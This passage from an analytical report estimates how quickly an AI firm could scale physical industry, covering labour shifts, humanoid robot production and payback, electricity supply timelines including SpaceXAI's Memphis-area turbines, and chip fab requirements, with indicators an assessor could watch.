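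Many workers would move slowly or not at all. If half of the freed workers switched, the last task would get 10.5 times its original labour, but if one in seven did, it would get only 3.7 times. In normal times, one in seven Americans who find work after unemployment cross between cognitive and other occupations, according to Korinek and colleagues, though more would cross if their old jobs disappeared. In their extreme scenario, where they assume that crossing becomes harder, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI because employers cannot get manual workers fast enough. Distance is also an obstacle, since an accountant in Manhattan would have to move house to work in an Ohio foundry.

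Equipment is a harder limit, because twenty times as many welders need twenty times as many welding stations, unless most of the existing ones were idle. Binder accepts that machine tools and construction workers would be scarce at first. In the economy he describes, the shortage eases because the economy eventually makes its own machines, but it does not ease for a firm trying to raise output from an existing plant.

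Until robots arrive, far more than one task in 20 will need people. Korinek and colleagues put 62.4% of US workers in cognitive occupations. If they all took manual or service jobs, the workforce in those jobs would grow 2.7-fold. This overstates the possible growth, because the 62.4% includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, who do much of their work in person. If AI freed only the 34% of labour that Epoch AI's task count suggests, the workforce on the remaining tasks would grow 1.5-fold.

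### The tenfold estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, is much more optimistic about this period. In its scenario, manual workers wear cameras and microphones while AI watches and advises them in real time. Better workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and a larger manual workforce would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

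The doubling from better workers is based on evidence that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, plus some allowance for AI making people better than today's best. Advice can improve workers' technique but can't give them strength or years of practice. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among novices. The study covered desk work with an early system, so it is a weak guide to how much a much better AI could help a machinist, but a 15% gain is far short of a doubling.

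The tripling looks too high for a country with many well-run plants. Forethought says that top firms are about three times as productive as the average, but Chad Syverson found that, within a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets only about twice as much output from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. Raising a middling plant to the level of a very good one would then add perhaps 40% to its output. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. An AI manager would be on duty all the time and might do better than any consultant. But Kristina McElheran and colleagues, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), found that US manufacturers tended to lose productivity when they first adopted AI and to gain later. Their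 data end in 2021, before today's AI agents existed.

Doubling the manual workforce across the US would be difficult, because about 60% of workers in cognitive occupations, or some 60 million people, would have to switch to manual work. One AI firm could plausibly double the staff of its own plants without waiting for the whole labour market to change, since all of US manufacturing employs fewer than 13 million people.

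### Multiplying the factors

Forethought's three factors overlap. A top firm is productive partly because it has better workers and newer machines, so multiplying a factor for good firms by one for good workers counts some of the gain twice. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each extra worker has equipment to use. By Forethought's figures, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both as billions), or 48 cents per dollar of capital. Raising output tenfold with the same capital would require $4.80 per dollar.

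The production function gives a fairer total. The table assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and a labour share of 57%, Jones and Tonetti's figure for the US car industry. Better management raises the output of both workers and machines, while having more or better workers raises only the labour input. The cautious case uses the 17% and 15% figures from the experiments and a workforce 1.5 times as large. The middle case is a judgement that allows for AI much better than anything in those studies.

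| Case | Better management | Better workers | More workers | Output from the same machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's factors | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5.2 times |
| Middle | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.3 times |
| Cautious | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 times |

Extra shifts could raise the middle case to about 3.5, because a plant that runs eight hours a day can put a second crew on the same machines. Steelworks, refineries and chip factories would gain nothing because they already run day and night.

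Shortages of inputs such as steel and electricity would limit a whole country's output but not a single plant's, because the plant's owner can outbid other buyers. Even in Binder's model of an investment boom with robots, electricity generation takes about four years to double. National output of physical goods could not rise tenfold in that time unless factories used far less electricity per unit.

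A two- to threefold gain, spread over several years, is therefore a reasonable planning assumption for plants that an AI firm directs. In the earlier calculation, where the firm's capital doubles every year, a 2.3-fold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a tenfold gain about 40 months. The firm gets that head start only if it keeps the AI for its own plants. If it sells the system to every manufacturer in the country, the host state's industrial base grows too.

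### What to measure

The most useful figure is output per hour worked in plants that the AI firm directs, compared with similar plants that it does not direct. An assessor should count output in physical units, such as tonnes or finished vehicles, because revenue also rises when prices do. The hours should include those of contractors and any of the AI firm's engineers on site. The comparison plants should make the same product with equipment of about the same age, and the assessor should choose them before the results come in. A firm that buys twenty factories will probably install its AI in a few at a time, so the factories still without it can serve as the comparison group.

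Output per worker can be misleading when a plant is hiring or buying equipment. If the plant doubles its staff without adding machines, total output may rise while output per worker falls, so the assessor also needs total output and output per machine-hour. New equipment raises output per worker, and this can be mistaken for a gain from AI.

A gain of 15% to 20% in the first year would match what good consultants achieved in India. If output per worker doubled within two years at several ordinary plants with their old machines, that would be strong evidence that AI direction works far better than past management reforms. The firm's progress has stalled if the gains are limited to one showcase factory, or if it raises manual wages sharply and still cannot fill its shifts.

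## Replacing manual workers with robots

A firm that keeps building plants has to keep hiring, however well AI directs its human workers. US manufacturing has roughly $415,000 of capital per worker, so $1 trillion of similar capital would need about 2.4 million workers, almost a fifth of the sector's current workforce. If the firm then doubled that capital every year, within two and a half years it would need as many workers as all of US manufacturing employs now. It could grow that fast only if machines did most of the manual work.

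### What a robot needs

Factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, including 354,000 in China and 38,500 in the United States. Most of these robots repeat a programmed movement, which works well when every part arrives in the same position, as on a car-welding line. People still do much of the work that varies, such as picking a part out of a heap or threading a cable through a panel.

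To take over those jobs, a robot needs hands that can handle both a heavy casting and a thin cable, plus cameras and touch sensors to track what it is holding. Software has to turn those readings into movement many times a second. The joints must survive years of constant use, and the power supply has to last a shift.

Better AI mainly solves the software problem. It helps with sensing too, because a better model gets more information out of an ordinary camera. It could also design a tougher hand, but someone would still have to build the hand and run it for months to find out whether it wears out. The power problem is closer to being solved. UBTech, a Chinese company, makes humanoids, which are robots of roughly human shape that can use stairs, tools and workbenches made for people. It rates its new Walker S3 for eight-hour shifts on two batteries that take 30 seconds to swap, according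 to *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026).

### The case that only control was missing

Binder argues that hardware has for decades been good enough to do skilled physical work under skilled control. People have handled radioactive material with remotely operated arms since the late 1940s, and have since used machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Until recently, only a person could control a machine skillfully enough, so remote operation made sense only where that person could not be present. Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could operate robots, which would make general-purpose robots worth building.

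This history shows that simple hands can do a surprising range of jobs, but not that they can do them fast enough for a factory. A remote operator at a nuclear site can spend ten minutes on a valve, while an assembly line may allow a minute for each step. An assessor could test whether the hardware is fast enough by timing the robot while a skilled person controls it. If it keeps up with the line, only the software is missing, and a firm with a large cognitive lead might supply that quickly. Otherwise, the firm needs better hardware as well.

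Robot makers still complain about hardware. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla had to make sure its Optimus humanoid would not wear out after a month of use, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). The hand is the most difficult part because its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but still withstand constant rubbing, and unlike skin they do not heal.

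Touch is also difficult for robots. In People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, who runs the Chinese sewing-robot company Aitu, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu. The robot deforms it with too much force and drops it with too little. A robot that has learned to handle one material may fail with the next.

Training data is also scarce. Language models learned from a vast stock of text, but nobody has comparable recordings of manual work. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots. It therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. A training centre in Cixi, in eastern China, has 40 robots and expects about 90 hours of useful practice a day in total, or little more than two hours per robot.

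Scarce training data would probably be the smallest obstacle for a firm with far better AI, since its models might learn from fewer examples or from simulation. Better control could also partly make up for robots' lack of a sense of touch. Better AI would help less with wear, because engineers can speed up an endurance test only so much before it stops resembling normal use.

### What robots do in late 2026

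Estimates of how many humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Two research firms put the world total at 19,100 and at more than 22,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies give higher figures for China alone. One claims that Chinese makers shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and another puts China's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The independent research firms' figures are close together and are safer to use. They imply shipments of about 40,000 to 50,000 robots a year.

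Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the total, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, the largest, says it shipped 9,700 robots in six months on revenue of almost $300 million, which is at most about $31,000 per robot. Unitree sells a child-sized model for around $13,500. It made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, so low prices do not necessarily mean selling at a loss.

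American makers are further behind on volume. Tesla has begun early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Musk expects reaching that rate to take at least another year, and deliveries to other companies to start around the end of 2027. Tesla's quarterly report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026). Boeriu's *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (2026) reports that a robot from the American company Figure AI arranges parts at BMW's plant there in the order the assembly line needs them. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) describes BMW's humanoid work as testing.

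Most humanoid robots sold so far are not replacing workers. The International Federation of Robotics told CNA that institutions and companies bought most of 2025's humanoids to develop AI models (*Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025*, 2026). In a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, the federation adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026).

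Robots already match or beat people at a few narrow jobs. People's Daily Online reports that the G2 robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 for a worker. In another trial, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, for one type of product and cloth. These are the companies' own results, and Lou says robots still cannot run a whole production flow without people.

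A robot with a 97% success rate at each step would make a ten-step product without a failure only 74% of the time. Failures also take up human time. If a robot worked at the G2's pace of 285 tasks an hour, failed on 3% of them, and needed a person for two minutes after each failure, it would use 17 minutes of human time every hour, so one person could look after only three robots. With one failure in a thousand tasks, the same person could look after about a hundred. The G2's perfect shift is consistent with that failure rate, but a single shift is too short to prove it.

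### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It has paid for itself after 1,000 hours, and a robot that never stops works 1,000 hours in six weeks. Over a full year of 8,760 hours, it would save $262,800. In general,

hours to pay back = price / (hourly wage × robot's output relative to a worker − running cost per hour)

The table applies this formula to less favourable cases, all with a $30 wage. The assumed $5 running cost covers repairs, electricity and a share of a supervisor's time.

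| Price of robot | Output relative to a worker | Hours worked a year | Running cost per hour | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Equal | 8,760 | None | 6 weeks |
| $100,000 | One third | 8,760 | None | 14 months |
| $100,000 | One third | 8,760 | $5 | 2.3 years |
| $30,000 | One third | 2,000 | $5 | 3 years |
| $100,000 | One third | 2,000 | None | 5 years |

The wage is realistic for an American factory, and buyers can already get humanoids for $30,000 or less. The other assumptions in the six-week case are unproven. No maker has shown that a robot at that price can match an average worker across ordinary factory jobs, let alone work around the clock without repairs or supervision. The price of a robot that capable is also uncertain. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that today's humanoids cost about $100,000, and assumes that costs fall by 20% each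 time production doubles. At that rate, the price would reach $30,000 after between five and six doublings, a roughly 42-fold increase in production.

The formula also works only if the robot lasts long enough to pay for itself. If it wore out after a month of continuous work, it would have replaced $21,900 of labour, and its owner would have lost about $8,000.

Aitu estimates that its sewing robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. That is much slower than six weeks, but Chinese garment workers earn far less than $30 an hour, so the robot should pay for itself sooner in a country with high wages. A payback of a year or two is attractive to most manufacturers and would be enough to start a boom in orders. The supply of robots would then determine how quickly a firm could build up a robot workforce.

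### How many robots the makers could supply

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand for them then becomes almost unlimited. They assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and mostly set aside robots that build other robots.

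They first looked at how past demand shocks changed production. American output of fighter planes, for instance, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases they consider most comparable, a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar shock, output of mature robots, such as industrial arms, would double every 10 to 16 months. Output of humanoids starts from a much smaller base and could grow faster, reaching 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

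Denain and Rivière then checked whether factories and parts could keep up. If money is not a constraint, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant is quicker. For parts, they divided current world output of each component by the number one humanoid needs. The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint.

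| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for thighs and other load-bearing joints | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

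These figures are upper limits because they leave no parts for other machines. The motors also need rare-earth magnets, which come mainly from China. If reducer makers expanded 10- to 30-fold under heavy demand, they could supply enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

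Better hands would tighten the limit because they need more reducers. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has about 22 reducers and fairly simple hands, while each hand in Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, the motor units that move the joints. Denain and Rivière warn that hands like these could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, today's output of 12 million a year would equip only about 210,000 robots. Existing suppliers may also be unable to make enough finger-sized gears. A firm could avoid much of the problem by using grippers wherever they are adequate, as in most warehouse work.

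So far, humanoid production is ahead of this scenario, in which output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Reaching that from the 2026 rate of about 50,000 would take two doublings in 21 months. By IDC's count, shipments in the first half of 2026 were 5.3 times those of a year earlier, a doubling about every five months. Factory space also looks manageable. UBTech's new plant can make 10,000 humanoids a year, at one every ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android*. Making 10,000 at that pace would take only about 1,670 hours, so the plant could probably make many more by adding shifts, if it could get the parts.

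The 2026 figures are weaker evidence about the years after 2027. Denain and Rivière think the present growth in humanoids is probably anomalous, because most buyers want them for research or marketing. Production has not yet seriously tested the supply of parts either, since 50,000 robots a year would use only a tenth of the world's output of planetary reducers. Tesla's Fremont line alone would need twice the world's present output of them at full speed, if Optimus used the same mix of parts as the robot in Denain and Rivière's list.

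The firm with $1 trillion of plant could replace its 2.4 million workers with about 550,000 robots if each robot matched a person's hourly output and never stopped, since it would work more than four times a person's yearly hours. If each robot produced only a third as much per hour as a worker, the firm would need about 1.6 million. Makers would take more than 30 years to supply that many at the 2026 rate. If nobody else bought any, this would fall to about 7 to 13 months at the 2030 rate that Denain and Rivière think clearly achievable. Until American production catches up, an American AI firm would also have to buy most of its robots from Chinese companies, and either government could block the sales.

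### Recognising a usable robot workforce

Output per hour worked is a better measure of whether robots are replacing workers than the number of robots delivered, because a firm can own thousands of robots that only practise or give demonstrations. The same measure suits plants where AI directs human workers, but here the hours must also include those of remote operators, who may work for a supplier in another country and not appear on the plant's payroll. If total hours fell by half or more at several ordinary plants, with no drop in output, the robots would be doing work that people used to do.

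The main doubt about durability would be resolved if maintenance records showed that the robots' original hands had lasted a few thousand working hours in a normal, dusty plant. An assessor could also choose a job that the robots have never practised and time how long they take to learn to do it at the speed of the line. If they needed a few days, the firm could move them between industries as it grew. If every new job took months of engineering, they would still be better than earlier industrial robots, but they would spread from one workstation to the next about as fast as earlier automation did.

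Repeat orders are good evidence too, if the customers are independent and pay full price after a trial. A firm has made little progress if most of its robots go to laboratories and its own training centres, or if it has to hire more remote operators each time it adds robots.

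## Getting enough electricity

The robots would use very little electricity. If each drew half a kilowatt, the 550,000 robots in the best case above would need less than 0.3 gigawatts (GW), about a quarter of what a large nuclear reactor produces. The furnaces, pumps and machine tools around them would need far more, and they would compete for electricity with the computers that run the firm's AI.

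### How much power the firm would need

US manufacturing uses roughly 100 GW on average, or almost 20 GW for each $1 trillion of its $5.4 trillion in capital. The firm's first $1 trillion of similar plant would therefore need slightly more power than New York State uses. If its capital then doubled every year, the firm would need about 150 GW after three years and about 600 GW after five, which is more than the whole United States uses now. Better design could lower these figures, while a firm that concentrated on metals or chips would need more.

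According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which is an average of 55 GW. Data centres designed for AI account for about a third of that, and the IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030. The IEA has also projected that by then the United States will use more electricity to process data than to make aluminium, steel, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined (Energy Connects, 2025).

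American power stations have a combined capacity of about 1,300 GW. Developers added 53 GW in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But 28% of the 86 GW is batteries, which only store power. Another 51% is solar, which averages about a quarter of its rated capacity over a year, so the new plants would supply perhaps 20 GW on average. S&P Global (2026) puts 2026 additions from gas, nuclear, hydro and geothermal at under 9 GW in total.

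### How long each source takes

The table gives approximate waits for a new American buyer in late 2026.

| Source or equipment | Wait | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid connection | 5 to 10 years in crowded areas | Studies and new power lines |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years | Factory capacity |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years | Factory capacity |
| Engines, small turbines, fuel cells | A few months to 2 years | Factory capacity and air permits |
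| Solar with batteries, off the grid | 1 to 3 years | Land, permits and construction |
| Restarting a closed reactor | 2 to 4 years | Repairs and inspections |
| New reactor | About 10 years | Licensing and construction |

Before connecting a large new load, a grid operator has to check whether its lines and power stations can supply it, and often has to build more. In Texas, the queue of large users grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, although the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of those projects, but the operator still has to study them.

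An electricity user can often connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to cut back when power is short. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), calculated that existing American power stations could supply 98 GW of new load if the new users gave up 0.5% of their yearly consumption at the times of highest demand. An AI firm can cut back by delaying a training run or switching to batteries. It would still need transformers and a line to the site, and other data-centre owners want the same spare capacity.

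The wait for gas turbines has grown quickly. In April 2025 GE Vernova, a leading American maker, was selling turbines for delivery in 2028 (Energy Connects, *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers*, 2025). By July 2026 it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Its 116 GW backlog consisted of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations, and it shipped 3 GW in one quarter (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Siemens Energy has another 69 GW on order and Mitsubishi 35 GW (Jaffe, 2026).

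GE Vernova is aiming for output of 20 GW a year now, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand — and help a turbine-maker*. Even if it meets those targets, delivering the July backlog will take until about the end of 2030. It is increasing output by installing hundreds of new machines in existing factories. Turbine makers have reason to be careful about building new factories, because orders collapsed after a boom around 2000.

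A rich firm could still get its turbines early. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers will pay extra for faster delivery, and ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025. The firm could also pay another customer for its place in the queue. Neither payment would increase the world's supply of turbines, and a Mitsubishi executive told S&P Global that supply chains, not money, now limit how many the industry can deliver.

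Waiting for transformers, which change the voltage, delays almost every kind of project. The wait is two to three years, according to *The IEA Weighs in* by currentclimatedp. Manufacturers design each of the largest transformers for a particular site and wind the coils partly by hand, so they need trained workers as well as factory space.

Piston engines, small turbines and fuel cells (which turn gas into electricity without burning it) arrive sooner because they are small. Bloom Energy, an American maker of fuel cells, said in 2025 that it could make 2 GW of them a year by the end of 2026, enough for one or two of the largest AI sites. A site that relies on its own gas generators also needs spares, and the IEA calculates that such a site must install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. The IEA also doubts that generating on site is always quicker than waiting for the grid. *Key questions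 on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts planned on-site gas projects for US data centres at 47 GW. Developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of such projects, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030.

Solar power avoids the wait for turbines. To supply 1 GW day and night, a firm would need about 5 GW of panels, 16 GWh of batteries, and some gas engines for long cloudy spells. The panels would cover about 130 square kilometres, more than twice the area of Manhattan. Chinese factories can make over 1,000 GW of panels a year, though tariffs keep most of them out of the US. Batteries are also plentiful. The world added about 110 GW of them to power systems in 2025, according to *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (Razzouk, 2026).

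Nuclear power can contribute little this decade. Owners have set out to restart three closed American plants, which have a combined capacity of about 2.2 GW. The last two reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build, while Chinese builders take five or six.

### SpaceXAI's gas turbines

SpaceXAI, the AI division that SpaceX formed after buying xAI, has gone furthest in generating its own power. The grid could not supply its data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, soon enough, so SpaceXAI brought in portable gas turbines. In July 2025 the county gave it a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 megawatts at its first site, after months of complaints that it was running more than 15 turbines without a permit.

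For its second site, Colossus 2, the company put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It installed 27 between August and December 2025, according to the lawsuit described in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026). By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69, and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney). The company reached that capacity in about a year, while a buyer of large turbines would still have been waiting for the first delivery.

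The company moved this fast partly because Mississippi let portable turbines run for up to a year without air permits. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2 would threaten national security. The judge refused that request on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected the company's own motion to dismiss, including its argument that the turbines were exempt "mobile sources" (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). She has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law. The company has said that removing all the unpermitted turbines will take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

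Fines are unlikely to stop a firm like this. SpaceXAI expects to pay up to $6.1 million for starting construction in Southaven without water permits (Rozier, 2026, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*). The research firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so one drawing 1,000 megawatts would earn $6.1 million in about five hours. An order to switch off the turbines would cost far more, so courts and permit offices have real power over the firm if they choose to use it.

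### Which delays better planning could shorten

A firm with much better AI could save the most time on paperwork and engineering studies. Software could test thousands of possible connection points in a day and find the few where a new load would need no new lines. It could also prepare a complete permit application in hours and schedule the work so that the transformer arrives when the foundations are ready. The firm could use it to find closed smelters and power stations that still have a high-capacity grid connection, and buy them before others noticed their value, but the supply of such sites is limited. The firm can also only speed up its own side of the process. The grid operator would have to accept the firm's studies, and a better application would not shorten a legally required 30-day comment period.

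Planning does much less to increase the supply of turbines. Turbine blades have to survive in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and the few foundries that can cast them are already busy. AI could raise the factories' output, but only if their owners cooperated. If GE Vernova achieved the 2.3-fold gain estimated earlier for an AI-directed plant, it would make 46 GW of turbines a year instead of 20. That would probably take several years, and every supplier of castings and forgings would have to increase its output by as much.

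Physical limits evidently do not account for much of the American delay. China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about eight times what the United States added in 2025. It did so with large equipment factories, trained crews and a government that wanted the plants built. A firm could hire crews and even build factories, but it could not provide that government support.

### Computing in orbit

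Satellites could power AI chips with sunlight and avoid the grid, local permits and objections from neighbours. SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. Projects launched so far are far smaller. A Chinese group put 12 computing satellites into orbit in May 2025, and that November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, a chip that uses about 0.7 kilowatts.

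SpaceX has said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 GW of computing annually. That would take 10,000 flights a year carrying 100 tonnes each, and all the world's rockets carried only a few thousand tonnes to orbit in 2025. Even if it worked, the satellites would power only the firm's computing. Its factories would still need electricity on the ground, though moving computing to orbit would leave more for them.

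### How long 100 gigawatts would take

Suppose the firm wants 100 GW of dependable power, about what US manufacturing uses now. It starts today, has plenty of money and uses every quick source at once. The assumptions are deliberately generous:

- Engines, small turbines and fuel cells provide the first power after one year and then add 3 GW a year, more than SpaceXAI managed in Southaven.
- Solar with batteries starts after two years and adds 9 GW a year. This would take about 45 GW of new panels annually, roughly as many as the whole country planned to install in 2026.
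- Flexible grid connections start after three years, once the transformers arrive, and add 8 GW a year. In six years the firm would take about a quarter of the spare capacity that Norris and colleagues found.
- Large turbines, bought from other customers, also start after three years. If the firm got a fifth of world output of about 50 GW a year and kept a third of its turbines as spares, it would add 7 GW a year.

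| Years from start | Engines and fuel cells | Solar with batteries | Flexible grid | Large turbines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 GW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 GW |
| 3 | 6 GW | 9 GW | 0 | 0 | 15 GW |
| 4 | 9 GW | 18 GW | 8 GW | 7 GW | 42 GW |
| 5 | 12 GW | 27 GW | 16 GW | 14 GW | 69 GW |
| 6 | 15 GW | 36 GW | 24 GW | 21 GW | 96 GW |

The firm would reach 100 GW in just over six years, at a cost of very roughly $500 billion. By then it would be adding 27 GW a year, more than the average output of all the generating capacity American developers planned to add in 2026. If it added only half as much each year, it would need almost ten years. Adding twice as much each year would shorten the time only to a little over four years, because the first deliveries would arrive no sooner.

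If the firm's capital doubled every year, its plants would need 100 GW in less than two and a half years, not counting computing. Buying existing factories would help, but new ones would have to wait for power.

### What to watch

The figure to track is how many megawatts the firm actually uses outside data centres. Announced capacity is a poor guide because developers are building only 5.6 GW of the 70 GW of on-site power they have proposed for data centres, according to currentclimatedp. Satellite images can show whether turbines are installed and running, and air permits list their size.

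A firm preparing to industrialise would have to place large orders years ahead. An assessor should look for bulk purchases of transformers, payments to other customers for their turbine deliveries, and stakes in transformer or turbine manufacturers. The clearest sign of success would be several gigawatts of new supply serving the firm's factories, with as much again due within a year.

A firm is stuck on electricity supply if it is storing chips because it cannot power them, or if it keeps replacing temporary generators with other temporary ones. It has also made little progress towards becoming an industrial power if its electricity use doubles every year but all the increase goes to data centres.

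## What a leading-edge chip factory requires

AI firms do not manufacture the chips in their data centres, though Google and a few others design their own. Robots and machine tools need chips too, but a motor controller uses a simple kind that older factories make cheaply. AI models run on leading-edge chips, which only three companies make, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply*. They are Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), by far the largest, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. An AI firm that wanted to be independent of all three would need its own chip factory, or fab.

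### From wafer to processor

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. One machine deposits a thin film of material on it, and another coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that changes where light hits it. A lithography machine then projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto the wafer, repeating it until it covers the surface. A chemical bath washes away part of the photoresist, and etching removes the film that is no longer covered. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, heat the wafer, clean it, polish it flat and inspect the result. The cycle then starts again for the next layer. A leading-edge chip has roughly 80 or more patterned layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above, and takes more than a thousand steps to make.

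The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has about one-fortieth the wavelength of green light. Once the wafer is complete, technicians test the chips, cut them apart and package them. Packaging an AI processor means joining one or more large chips to several stacks of memory with thousands of tiny connections, which is a difficult manufacturing process in itself.

A mistake at almost any step can ruin a chip, and later steps rarely repair it. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of chips survive (0.9999^1000). If each succeeds 99.9% of the time, which would be an excellent rate in most factories, only about 37% survive.

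Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It is lower for large chips, because a stray particle is more likely to land on them. Engineers often estimate it as

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.1, a phone chip of 1 cm² has a yield of 90% and an AI chip of 8 cm² has a yield of 45%. Halving the defects raises the first figure to 95% and the second to 67%. Designers can also rescue some large chips by switching off the faulty parts.

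### The building and the machines

A firm that can raise $1 trillion can afford a fab. Semiconductor Digest puts the cost at over $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building, citing Exyte, a company that has worked on almost 300 fabs. Exyte's example fab has 40,000 square metres of clean room and 2,000 machines, each with about 50 pipes and cables to connect. In the most advanced plants, a cubic metre of air may contain no more than ten virus-sized particles, according to Quartz. Air handling, exhaust and pure-water systems make up close to two-thirds of the building's cost.

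Construction times differ greatly between countries. The table shows Exyte's figures, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

| Place | Permits and design before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Europe | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
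| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |

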